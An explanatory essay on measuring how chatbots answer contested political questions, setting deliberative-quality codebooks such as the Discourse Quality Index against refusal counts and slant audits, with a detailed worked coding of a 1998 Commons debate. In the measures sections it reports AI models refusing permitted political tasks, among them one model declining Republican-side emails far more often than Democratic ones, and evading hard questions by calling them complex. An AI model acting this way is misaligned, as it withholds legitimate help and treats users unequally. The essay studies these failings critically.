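# Scoring language model answers on contested questions with measures of deliberative quality

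## The question and the ideas behind it

Deliberative quality is how well a text meets the norms of reasoned public discussion, which are to give reasons, respect other people and engage with opposing arguments. Political scientists rate it with a codebook, a set of written rules for scoring a text in several categories. The best-known codebook is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues published in *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003) and tried out on a debate in the British House of Commons. Many people now take political questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a similar codebook might be a way to judge the answers. Two simpler alternatives are the refusal rate, which is the share of questions a model declines to answer, and the slant score, which measures how far an answer favours one political side.

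Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should adopt rent control. This is a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree because of values, evidence or both. People disagree about the evidence on how much a cap on rents discourages building. Even with perfect data, they would still disagree about the policy because their values differ. Some care most about tenants who might have to leave, others about owners' freedom to set a price, and others about people still looking for a flat.

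The model might refuse, saying that it does not take sides on political issues and that the user could try the local paper. It might give a neutral overview, saying that supporters want to keep people in their homes, opponents fear a housing shortage, and the choice depends on one's priorities. Or it might argue that the city should cap yearly rent increases for sitting tenants and exempt new buildings, because the cap protects people who cannot easily move and the exemption leaves developers a reason to build. This last answer would also acknowledge that owners may let older flats run down, which is a real drawback of the plan.

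A refusal rate only separates the refusal from the other two answers. A slant score puts the overview near the middle and the recommendation somewhere on the tenants' side. But a model that replied "Yes, landlords are greedy" would also have answered and favoured tenants, so it could score the same as the careful recommendation on both measures. Similarly, a model could produce a perfectly balanced overview by setting one slogan next to another. Neither measure captures how well an answer is reasoned, which is what a codebook for deliberative quality is supposed to assess.

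### Reasons that others could accept

The norms in these codebooks come from deliberative democracy, a family of theories about what makes political decisions legitimate, or rightfully binding on people who voted against them. Deliberative democrats think legitimacy depends on the reasons behind a decision and not only on the vote count. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, credit the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas more than anyone with reviving the idea. In a passage that Baynes (2010) quotes in *Deliberative Democracy and Public Reason*, Habermas makes a norm's validity depend on whether everyone it might affect could accept it for good reasons. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen stated the test more precisely in 1989, writing that an outcome is legitimate if and only if free and equal people could agree to it by reasoning together. Both tests require only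 that people could agree, so supporters of a decision don't have to persuade every opponent, but they do have to offer reasons that an opponent could take seriously.

The rival view is aggregative democracy, which takes people's preferences as they stand and combines them, by a vote or by something like a cost-benefit analysis. Gutmann and Thompson contrast the two using a case from Oregon. In the early 1990s the state had too little money for everything that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, might cover. A commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, and put capping a tooth far above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings, took objections, and revised the list into one that most observers thought better. When legislators saw which treatments the budget would still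 cut, they found more money. This is a single case with no comparison, and Gutmann and Thompson concede that deliberation did not settle everything, because the legislature had to decide what remained by majority vote. Still, it illustrates what they think a tally misses. A slant score is rather like a tally, because it measures which way an answer leans but not the reasons behind it.

Deliberative democrats do not expect good discussion to end every dispute. Gutmann and Thompson trace moral disagreement to scarce resources, limited generosity, incompatible values and incomplete understanding. They reserve the term "deliberative disagreement" for conflicts in which nobody can reasonably reject any of the competing views, and abortion is one of their examples. "Contested question" is a broader term because it also covers disputes that better evidence might one day settle. Neither kind of dispute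 has an answer key, so a grader cannot mark a verdict on rent control right or wrong, but can assess whether the answer offers people who would reject that verdict reasons they could weigh.

### From a theory to a codebook

Theorists had claimed that deliberation leads to better-informed preferences and more legitimate decisions. Testing this requires a measure of how deliberative a debate is, and in 2003 political scientists had few. Steenbergen and colleagues knew of two earlier attempts, one on German newspaper coverage of abortion and the other on a mediation over a waste incinerator in the town of Neuss. Neither researcher had tested whether a different reader would arrive at the same scores. For their Discourse Quality Index (DQI), Steenbergen and colleagues therefore took from Habermas's rules for a good discussion only what a reader can observe in a transcript, such as whether speakers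 justify what they want and how they treat the other side.

They omitted one of Habermas's rules, authenticity, which requires speakers to sincerely hold the positions they state. Judging authenticity would mean comparing what speakers say they want with what they really want, and a transcript records only what they say.

Coding in this field means reading a text and giving it a score in each category of the codebook. The coder is either a trained person or a language model working from the same rules. In the February 1998 Commons debate on women's issues, the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan asked the government to keep supporting a fair-play scheme for women but gave no reason. She scored 0 on the DQI's justification scale, which runs from 0 to 3. Beverly Hughes of Labour wanted family-friendly employment policies to cover fathers too, and she scored 3 because she gave three complete reasons.

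Reliability is the extent to which different coders, or the same coder on two occasions, give the same text the same score. Two of the DQI's authors separately coded the 56 speeches in that debate that contained a proposal. They agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5 per cent.

Raw agreement can flatter a codebook, though. If nearly every speech deserves the same code, two coders will mostly agree even if neither is paying attention. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

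$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On respect for counterarguments, the two authors agreed 89.3 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.559. Counterarguments were rare in the debate, so most speeches got the code for "not applicable", and the formula implies that chance alone would have produced about 76 per cent agreement. On the level of justification, they agreed only 73.2 per cent of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.615, because chance would have produced only about 30 per cent agreement.

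These numbers are respectable, but they come from two people who had helped write the rules, so they are closer to a best case than to what a newly trained student would achieve.

A score is valid if it measures what its designers want it to measure, which is a separate matter from whether coders agree on it. If a codebook gave a rent-control answer one point for each "however", any two coders would agree on every answer, but the scores would be close to worthless, because a writer can use the word many times without answering a single objection. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they had several language models code 100 committee transcripts from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Agreement among the models could show that a codebook was clear, but not that it captured good deliberation. So they added a second measure, in which another model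 rated the same discussions as good or bad deliberation, three turns at a time, and human annotators validated its ratings. The rankings from every codebook they tried correlated with this measure at above 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is some evidence of validity, but the second measure also comes largely from a language model, so it may share the codebook scores' blind spots.

### Form and substance

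The form of an answer covers whether it gives reasons, what its tone is, and whether it engages with the other side. The substance is which claims and arguments appear in it, and whom they favour. Codebooks for deliberative quality are almost entirely about form. The survey *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes deliberation in terms of rationality, civility, interactivity and equality. All four dimensions concern how people argue with one another, and none specifies which arguments ought to come up. Steenbergen and colleagues report the criticism that Habermas attends too much to procedure. They accept that their own index, the DQI, leaves out the substance of arguments, and they advise coders to write notes on it alongside the scores.

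It makes sense to leave substance out of the codebook, because rewarding the right conclusion on rent control, for example, would require someone to settle the rent control debate first. The result would be a slant score with the preferred slant built in. A tenants' union and a landlords' association might, however, agree to judge form by the same rules.

Two more invented answers show the drawback of that neutrality. Both recommend rent control and give the same two well-developed reasons for it. The first then raises the objection that caps discourage building, calls it a serious concern and replies to it. The second does the same, just as courteously, with the objection that caps mean extra paperwork for landlords. A coder who follows the DQI should give both answers top marks for respect toward counterarguments, because that score depends on whether the speaker acknowledges and values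 an opposing argument, not on how strong the argument is. Yet someone who reads only the second answer will think that opponents of rent control have very little to say against it.

Philosophers have a version of this argument too. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair process makes any result legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* sets out David Estlund's objection that flipping a coin is also fair, and proceduralists reply that democracy is fair in a way that a coin flip is not. The entry places Habermas with those who want both a good procedure and results of reasonable quality. A codebook that scores only form therefore keeps the procedural part of the theory it grew out of and leaves out the quality of results.

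### What the evidence has to settle

Such codebooks are useful for scoring model answers only if coders agree on how to apply them. Two experts agreeing on a parliamentary debate is some evidence that coders can, but anyone who wants to grade thousands of answers will want language models to do the coding. Agreement may also be harder to interpret for model answers. If chatbots are nearly always polite, nearly every answer will get the same code for respect, and raw agreement will overstate how reliable the coding is, as it did with counterarguments in the Commons.

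These measures also raise the question of whose norms they apply. The DQI is based on the ideal of a German philosopher, Habermas, and Steenbergen's team applied it to a Westminster debate. Among the nine speeches that the coders could score on all five categories, those with more respect for other people's proposals tended to score worse on everything else. The team suspected that Britain's adversarial party politics might be the cause and that a country used to power-sharing could look different, but nine speeches are too few to settle this. They also mention a critic of Habermas who thinks humour helps to open up a debate, but the DQI has no category for humour. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge a related and more worrying objection, that unwritten ideas about proper deliberation can shut people out even when no formal rule does. Shizgal and colleagues built new codebooks from Knesset transcripts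 partly because they think fixed ones work poorly across different topics and cultures.

The remaining doubt, probably the hardest to remove, is whether good form can hide a slant, as in the answer about paperwork. Recent work shows that a high score for form can reveal little about what lies behind it. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had language models play Korean citizens in policy debates and used other models to score the speeches on parts of the DQI. The speeches scored at least as high for justification, respect and concern for the common good when the simulated citizens could not see one another's contributions as when they could. The experiment tested exchange, not political bias, but a measure that can miss the absence of any exchange might also miss a one-sided choice of arguments. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly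 warns against inferring deliberative substance from models' procedural fluency alone.

Most of the evidence comes from debates between people or discussions between models, and very little concerns a single answer to a single user. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a language model used the DQI to score turns in a group discussion among people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) is closer to ordinary chatbot use. This benchmark measures how models shift their users' views and compares those shifts with the ones produced by deliberative polls, in which citizens answer a survey before and after an informed discussion. It does not grade the text of the answers. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that scores single chatbot answers with the full DQI, so any ranking of the three rent-control answers by that index is an inference from other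 kinds of text.

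## Audits that count refusals and measure slant

Many audits have measured refusals and political slant in chatbot answers, and their results can look contradictory. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested chatbot models for the Washington Post and found that OpenAI's gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers to American political questions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election and found OpenAI's mostly neutral. Judging whether these findings conflict requires knowing how auditors turn answers into scores.

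### From a pile of answers to a number

For its audit, the Chalmers team took 97 policy propositions from three popular online quizzes that match Swedish voters with parties, and added ten of its own. One proposition was that Sweden should introduce an aviation tax. The team combined each of the 107 propositions with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a speech or a social media caption, all adapted from real users' requests to chatbots. Each task had a neutral version, one that asked the model to treat the proposition as a good idea, and one that asked it to treat the proposition as a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 across the six models.

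Models can answer the same question differently each time, so many auditors ask more than once. Schaul put each question to each model five times to check that the answers were stable. The Chalmers team sent each prompt once, at the setting that makes output least random, and relied on the 77 tasks for variety.

A person or a model then has to classify the answers. In the Chalmers audit, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted every text into one of six categories: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, and refusal. It classified 1,301 of 146,350 usable texts as refusals, or 0.9 per cent. The refusal rate ranged from 0.1 per cent for Mistral's model to 2.9 per cent for DeepSeek's.

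Even this count depends on a judgment about how to treat blank responses. There were 1,952 of them, 1,720 from DeepSeek, almost always because the model had reached its length limit. The team treated them as missing data, which seems reasonable for a technical fault. If it had counted them as refusals, DeepSeek's refusal rate would have been nearly 10 per cent.

For the slant score, the team turned the five remaining categories into numbers from +2 (only pro) to −2 (only con) and took the average for each model on each proposition. When the team asked Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to write about introducing a third legal gender, it produced 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con. It also refused three times, and refusals drop out of the average:

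$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} \approx -0.46$$

Finally, an auditor has to choose what counts as neutral. On the Chalmers scale, zero means neither for nor against the proposition as worded, which isn't the same as neither left nor right. To look for political slant, the team compared the scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the propositions. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, with average distances of 1.45 to 1.52 points, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

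The quizzes also require every party to agree or disagree, so no party ever scores zero. A model that was neutral on everything would therefore score closest to the party with the mildest positions, even if it had no affinity with that party.

Researchers in Denmark had models take positions on statements from Danish candidate quizzes and placed the results on two political dimensions, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Schaul looked for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments in the text of models' answers.

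Using a model to classify answers adds a further risk. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A classifier with that bias could also label a neutral answer as left-leaning. Schaul sorted the answers by hand, and a model he used on the repeat runs matched his sorting in 98 per cent of cases. The Chalmers team had set aside 540 texts for two human coders to check, but the coders had not finished when the team published.

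### Three audits and a disagreement about GPT

In the largest study of perceived slant, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models in 2025, removed the models' names and asked ordinary Americans to compare the answers in pairs. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people. Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers saw nearly every model as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

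The best evidence is that readers from both parties saw a left-wing slant. If only Republicans had seen it, the result might have reflected their own views more than the models' answers. OpenAI objected that it tries to be neutral. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the three researchers replied that they were measuring how users perceive a model's default slant, not what the company intended. The study also found that when the models were instructed to be neutral, readers saw less slant, especially Republicans.

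Schaul reused these questions a year later with newer models and a much tighter limit of 30 words per answer. He recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. OpenAI's model gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Its answers favoured abolishing the electoral college, taxing the wealthy more and overturning *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, took left-leaning positions 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

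The Chalmers team counted a model as having a clear tendency on a proposition if at least half of its texts from the neutral prompts fell into the same category. GPT had a neutral tendency on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok tended to write exclusively supportive texts on 50 propositions, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model had a clear tendency to oppose any proposition.

That last result probably has more to do with the prompts than with politics. One of the team's examples of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is practically a request for the case in favour. The scores on gender also suggest this. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The two parties most strongly in favour of the repeal were firmly against the third gender, so a model with settled political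 views would be unlikely to support both, but a model that goes along with whatever it is asked to write about would. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, which is a consistent conservative position. It also differed from the others on migration and crime, and I trust those differences more than the absolute scores because all six models were given the same wording.

The two findings about GPT come from quite different tests:

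| | Schaul | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest, version of 5 May 2026 |
| Language and topics | English, American politics | Swedish, Swedish politics |
| Request | Answer a political question | Write a text about a proposition |
| Length | At most 30 words | Up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Classifier | A reporter | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Neutral means | Both left and right positions appear | Descriptive, unclear or roughly balanced |
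| Result for GPT | 80 per cent of answers only left-leaning | Mostly neutral on 77 of 107 propositions |

The version names for the Post's test come from The Decoder, and those for the Chalmers audit come from the Chalmers team. The names may refer to models that behave differently, and neither audit rules that out. The audits' definitions of neutral make the gap harder to explain, though. An answer that argues for the left and mentions one right-wing objection counts as two-sided in the Post's test, but the Chalmers classifier would put it in a "mostly" category. The Post's standard for balance was therefore easier to meet, yet GPT did worse on it.

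Length and task are better candidates. A 30-word answer has room for a verdict and a reason, but an essay can also cover objections. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, objected that the Post's test gave Claude less room for context than it normally has. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words 93 per cent of the time, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. It may instead show what a model leaves out first when space is short. Readers in the 2025 study also found OpenAI's models the most slanted when the answers were longer, although those models were older. OpenAI said it could not replicate the Post's results. Giving one version of GPT the same questions at both lengths would do much to settle whether length matters.

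Question format can shift results even further. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues. The questions often named two sides to choose from, such as whether Turkey or Greece is right about the Aegean islands, and the models took a side in almost every case. The direction of Grok's slant also varies between audits. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test of more than 3,100 questions by the company Forum AI, in which Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right.

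### The developers' own tests

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring language models bought by the federal government to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Hall, who co-wrote the reader study, complained in *AI’s Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet offered guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. OpenAI and Anthropic each published its own test that autumn, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's to the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

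Anthropic's test uses mirrored prompts, which are pairs of requests that differ only in asking for opposite political sides. An auditor might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of rent control and then for one against it. This method is attractive because the auditor only has to check whether the model treats the two requests alike, without deciding where the political centre lies.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that range from essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria. The first, even-handedness, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second is whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third is whether the model refuses.

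| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

(A dash marks a figure that Anthropic's text does not give.)

The first two columns measure different things. Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94 per cent of the time but mentioned opposing views in only 35 per cent of its answers. A model can get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays, one for each political camp. That treats the camps fairly, but a real user normally requests and reads only one of the essays.

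When Anthropic checked its grader against others, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. This suggests that the grading is reliable but is little evidence that it is valid. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs down because that answer had not done what the user asked.

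Later Claude models have scored higher. Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. By October the figure was 99 per cent for three newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. It ran 36 mirrored pairs on two of the models, and graders from other companies judged between 34 and 36 of the pairs even-handed. A test this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 82 to 100 per cent. If the 99 per cent figure is right, Anthropic's test is now of little use for comparing its best models, because they score so close to the maximum.

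OpenAI took a different route. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics. The five run from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
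- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side
- refusing without a valid reason

The worst bias scores for the older models GPT-4o and o3 were 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models did about 30 per cent better. Neutral questions produced little bias, and emotionally charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

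OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes, homework and code, so the figure understates the rate among political responses. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts politics, public policy and social issues at about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude. If ChatGPT's share were similar, the rate among political responses would be at most about 0.17 per cent. This is still far below the Post's 80 per cent, which suggests that the two tests count different things. The Post asked blunt policy questions with a 30-word limit, which are not typical requests, and it counted any answer with arguments from only one side, however mild.

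Several of these criteria resemble deliberative norms. OpenAI's rule against dismissing the user is close to respect, and both companies check for opposing views. Anthropic's comparison of depth and evidence partly covers the quality of reasons, but it only checks whether the two sides got equally good ones. The criteria differ most clearly from the DQI on opinions. A model that recommended a cap on rents, gave its reasons and admitted the drawbacks would lose marks with OpenAI for stating a political opinion as its own, but would earn credit on the DQI for defending a proposal well. The companies want a model that helps people deliberate, whereas the DQI is designed for people who take part in the debate.

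### Counting perspectives instead of sides

*DEBATEQA* comes closer to measuring what an answer contains. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,941 debatable questions. They cite Habermas to support the idea that a good answer should include diverse perspectives. For each question, they gathered documents from domains they considered trustworthy, then had GPT-4 extract the different points of view and expand each into a short "partial answer". Three people checked the results and threw out 767 partial answers.

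Their first measure, Perspective Diversity, tests how much of this material a model's answer covers. A second, smaller language model reads the answer, and the researchers calculate how well it can then predict each partial answer. The quantity they use is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

$$\text{P.D.} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PPL}(PA_i \mid A), \qquad \text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(y_j \mid X, y_{<j})\right)$$

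Here $A$ is the answer, $PA_i$ is one of the $n$ partial answers, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the text the small model has to predict. If the small model gave every token a probability of one in ten, perplexity would be 10. An answer that contains a point of view makes the matching partial answer easier to predict, so a lower total means better coverage. For the second measure, Dispute Awareness, a model judges yes or no whether the answer acknowledges that people disagree.

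Perspective Diversity matched human preferences well. Across 500 responses, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.825, compared with 0.706 for a grader built on the much larger GPT-4o. The 12 models that Xu and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were generally good at noticing a dispute but varied much more in how well they covered the perspectives involved. Neither measure accounts for whether an answer weighs the perspectives against one another, so an answer that only lists many perspectives could score as well as one that weighs them.

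### What the measures miss

A refusal can be the right response, for example when someone asks for a fake notice that sends voters to the wrong polling station. Refusing to settle abortion with a single "yes" or "no" is also defensible. But a model that answers every hard question by saying it is complex may never be counted as refusing. The refusal rate also depends heavily on the format. Brookings found that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes, yet in the Chalmers writing tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro and the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused less than 1 per cent of the time. OpenAI tries to separate good refusals from bad by penalising only those without a valid reason, but then the grader has to judge the reason, so the measure is no longer a simple count.

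Counting refusals can reveal unequal treatment that scores for text quality miss. In The Stochastic Parrot's small test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email to a neighbour for the Republican side in 7 of 10 attempts and for the Democratic side in 1 of 10. A codebook would have had nothing to score in those eight cases, and the emails the model did write might all have been excellent.

A careful answer and a slogan can get the same slant score, as the rent-control examples showed, and averaging the scores loses more information. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model can average zero because most of its texts are neutral or because its supportive and opposing texts cancel out. Their neutral category also includes unclear texts, so an empty answer can score zero too.

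Defenders of slant scores can reply that the scores are meant to detect a pattern across many answers, not to grade reasoning. A model could defend the left-wing position on 30 issues courteously and with good reasons, and a reader would have no cause for complaint until they saw the whole set. Users seem to care about slant too. Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party, and that they like it when a model tries to describe the different arguments. This is some evidence that users want both neutrality and deliberation, and a reason to measure slant alongside deliberative quality.

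The hardest problem for all these tests is that balance can mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side. One of DebateQA's questions is how crop circles form, and its illustration lists extraterrestrial visitors as a point of view alongside natural causes. An answer that leaves out extraterrestrials would tend to score worse for coverage. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, gave both sides even on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and polarisation at the University of Michigan, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups. Other scholars argue that a middle position is itself a position and tends to help the stronger side.

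Hall responds by separating questions a chatbot can simply answer, such as the speed of light, from most political questions, which require people to add their values to the facts. Anthropic similarly asks for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is missing, and for accuracy everywhere. This works well enough at the extremes but helps less with rent control, where people dispute both the values and the facts. Suppose an auditor sends a mirrored pair of prompts, one asking what research supports rent control and the other what research opposes it. If one body of research is much stronger, accurate answers will be unequal, and a grader looking for equally strong evidence will mark the model down. To avoid that mistake, the grader would have to assess the research on rent control, and mirrored prompts were supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

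## How the coding schemes score a text

Steenbergen and colleagues built the DQI by turning Habermas's norms into seven categories, each with a few numbered codes. The codes concern only how a speaker argues, so a coder does not have to assess the research on rent control. Two later schemes work differently. The communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley designed hers for group discussions, and AQuA is an automated score for online comments. The same text can score well on one scheme and badly on another.

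### What a DQI coder scores

The unit of analysis is the speech, meaning one person's contribution at one point in a debate. An interruption counts as a separate speech, and someone who speaks three times gets three sets of codes.

The coder scores only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, which is a proposal about what decision people should or should not make. Clarifying questions and unrelated remarks don't count, and a speech with no demand gets no score. Steenbergen's team chose this rule because Habermas's discourse ethics is about how people settle what they ought to do, and a demand states a speaker's position on that. A neutral overview of rent control might go unscored, since it proposes nothing.

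Coders sometimes have to interpret a speech to find the demand. In the 1998 Commons debate on women's issues, Labour's Margaret Hodge complained that the previous government had put a man in charge of representing women's issues. The coders read this as a demand that female politicians do the job. The *Appendix* of instructions for coders (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009) requires a supporting quotation for every code, so that others can see how the coder reached it.

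| Category | Norm behind it | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Everyone can take part freely | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | People give reasons for their claims | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | People consider the common good | 0: group interests; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged |
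| Respect for groups | Empathy and solidarity | 0: only negative remarks; 1: no explicit remarks either way; 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for demands | People take others' proposals seriously | 0 to 2, as for groups |
| Respect for counterarguments | People weigh the alternatives | 0: speaker ignores them; 1: mentions but degrades them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | People aim for a consensus | 0: speaker holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2: offers one that fits this debate |

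To score the level of justification, the coder checks whether the speaker connects the reason to the demand. Jacqui Lait, a Conservative, wanted parents to produce receipts when they claimed a childcare allowance, because otherwise they could spend the money on washing machines. She scored 1 because she offered no argument or evidence that parents would do this. A speaker can leave the connection unsaid if everyone in the debate would clearly understand it. Any two complete justifications earn the top code, 3, even if neither is convincing. A 2009 revision, outlined on the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* page, added a separate code for speakers who examine a problem in depth from several viewpoints.

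A speaker can receive more than one code for content. When Jackie Ballard, a Liberal Democrat, criticised a cut to the benefit for single parents, she talked about people on income support who had no savings. This counts as concern for the least advantaged (2b), a principle from the philosopher John Rawls. She also said that forcing carers out to work was not in society's best interests, which counts as an appeal to the greatest good (2a). She received a 0 as well because, like every other speaker in the debate, she mentioned a particular group.

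A single remark can decide a code for respect. When Lait raised a concern about pension funding, the minister Harriet Harman replied that she "raises an important issue" and that the government was consulting actuaries as part of its review. Harman got a 3 for respect toward counterarguments, although she had not answered the objection. Steenbergen and colleagues found that coders had trouble consistently applying a finer scale that weighed positive remarks against negative ones. They left out personal politeness because institutions often require it, and required politeness reveals little about genuine respect.

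Nobody in the debate offered a compromise, so all 56 speeches scored 0 for constructive politics. The team took its example of a 2 from a 1997 debate on fox hunting, in which the Labour MP Michael Foster wanted to ban hunting with dogs but proposed an exemption to meet the concerns of Welsh sheep farmers.

Authenticity is the only norm without a category, because Steenbergen's team feared that guessing at speakers' sincerity would add large and possibly systematic errors. Coders still sometimes have to judge sincerity, as *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) shows with another exchange from the 1998 debate. A Conservative MP argued that quotas for women lower standards. A Labour MP said she agreed, noting that quotas had favoured men for centuries. Her reply looks respectful in the transcript, and a coder needs to know the context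 to see that it is sarcastic.

### One speech through the codes

David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, intervened while the Conservative Caroline Spelman was speaking. He asked whether she agreed that there was "a further point" in favour of taxing men and women separately. He said that abused women sometimes find it hard to leave home and that "separate taxation helps women to have the courage to move out".

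Steenbergen and colleagues gave this speech a 2 for justification. Rendel gives one complete justification: he demands separate taxation because abused women need to be able to leave, and he explains how the policy would help them do so. The speech's codes for participation (1), mentioning a group's interests (0) and constructive politics (0) are also certain, because every speech in the debate received the same ones.

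The team did not publish the remaining codes, but the rules suggest what they should be. Rendel says nothing explicitly good or bad about abused women, so respect for groups would be 1. He seems to agree with Spelman, so the coder would leave respect for demands blank. Respect for counterarguments would also be blank, unless someone had already argued against separate taxation. In that case, Rendel ignored the argument and would get a 0.

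The hardest decision is whether he also appealed to the common good. Coders can award a 2b for mentioning a group that is clearly among the least advantaged. Steenbergen and colleagues give poor women as an example, and abused women might qualify too. But they also list abused women as an example of a group interest, so two careful coders could disagree.

### Why the total varies with the debate

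The DQI has no fixed formula for an overall score. Steenbergen and colleagues expect scores in the categories to rise and fall together in general, but not in every debate, so they look at the data before deciding which ones to add up.

The total score for the 1998 debate leaves out participation, constructive politics and references to group interests, because every speech had the same code on each, so including them would not separate good speeches from bad. It also leaves out respect for demands and for counterarguments, which applied to too few speeches. The total, from 0 to 6, is the sum of justification (0 to 3), respect for groups (0 to 2) and a point for any appeal to the common good. These three were strongly correlated, at 0.78 to 0.82. Rendel's total is 3 without the common-good point and 4 with it. The median speech scored 4.

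Dropping constants makes sense if the aim is to compare speeches within one debate. But totals from different debates may then contain different categories, so a 4 in one is not necessarily equivalent to a 4 in another. Dropping constants also hides failings that all the speakers share. Nobody offered a compromise in the five hours of this debate, which is arguably the most important fact about its quality, but this has no effect on the total.

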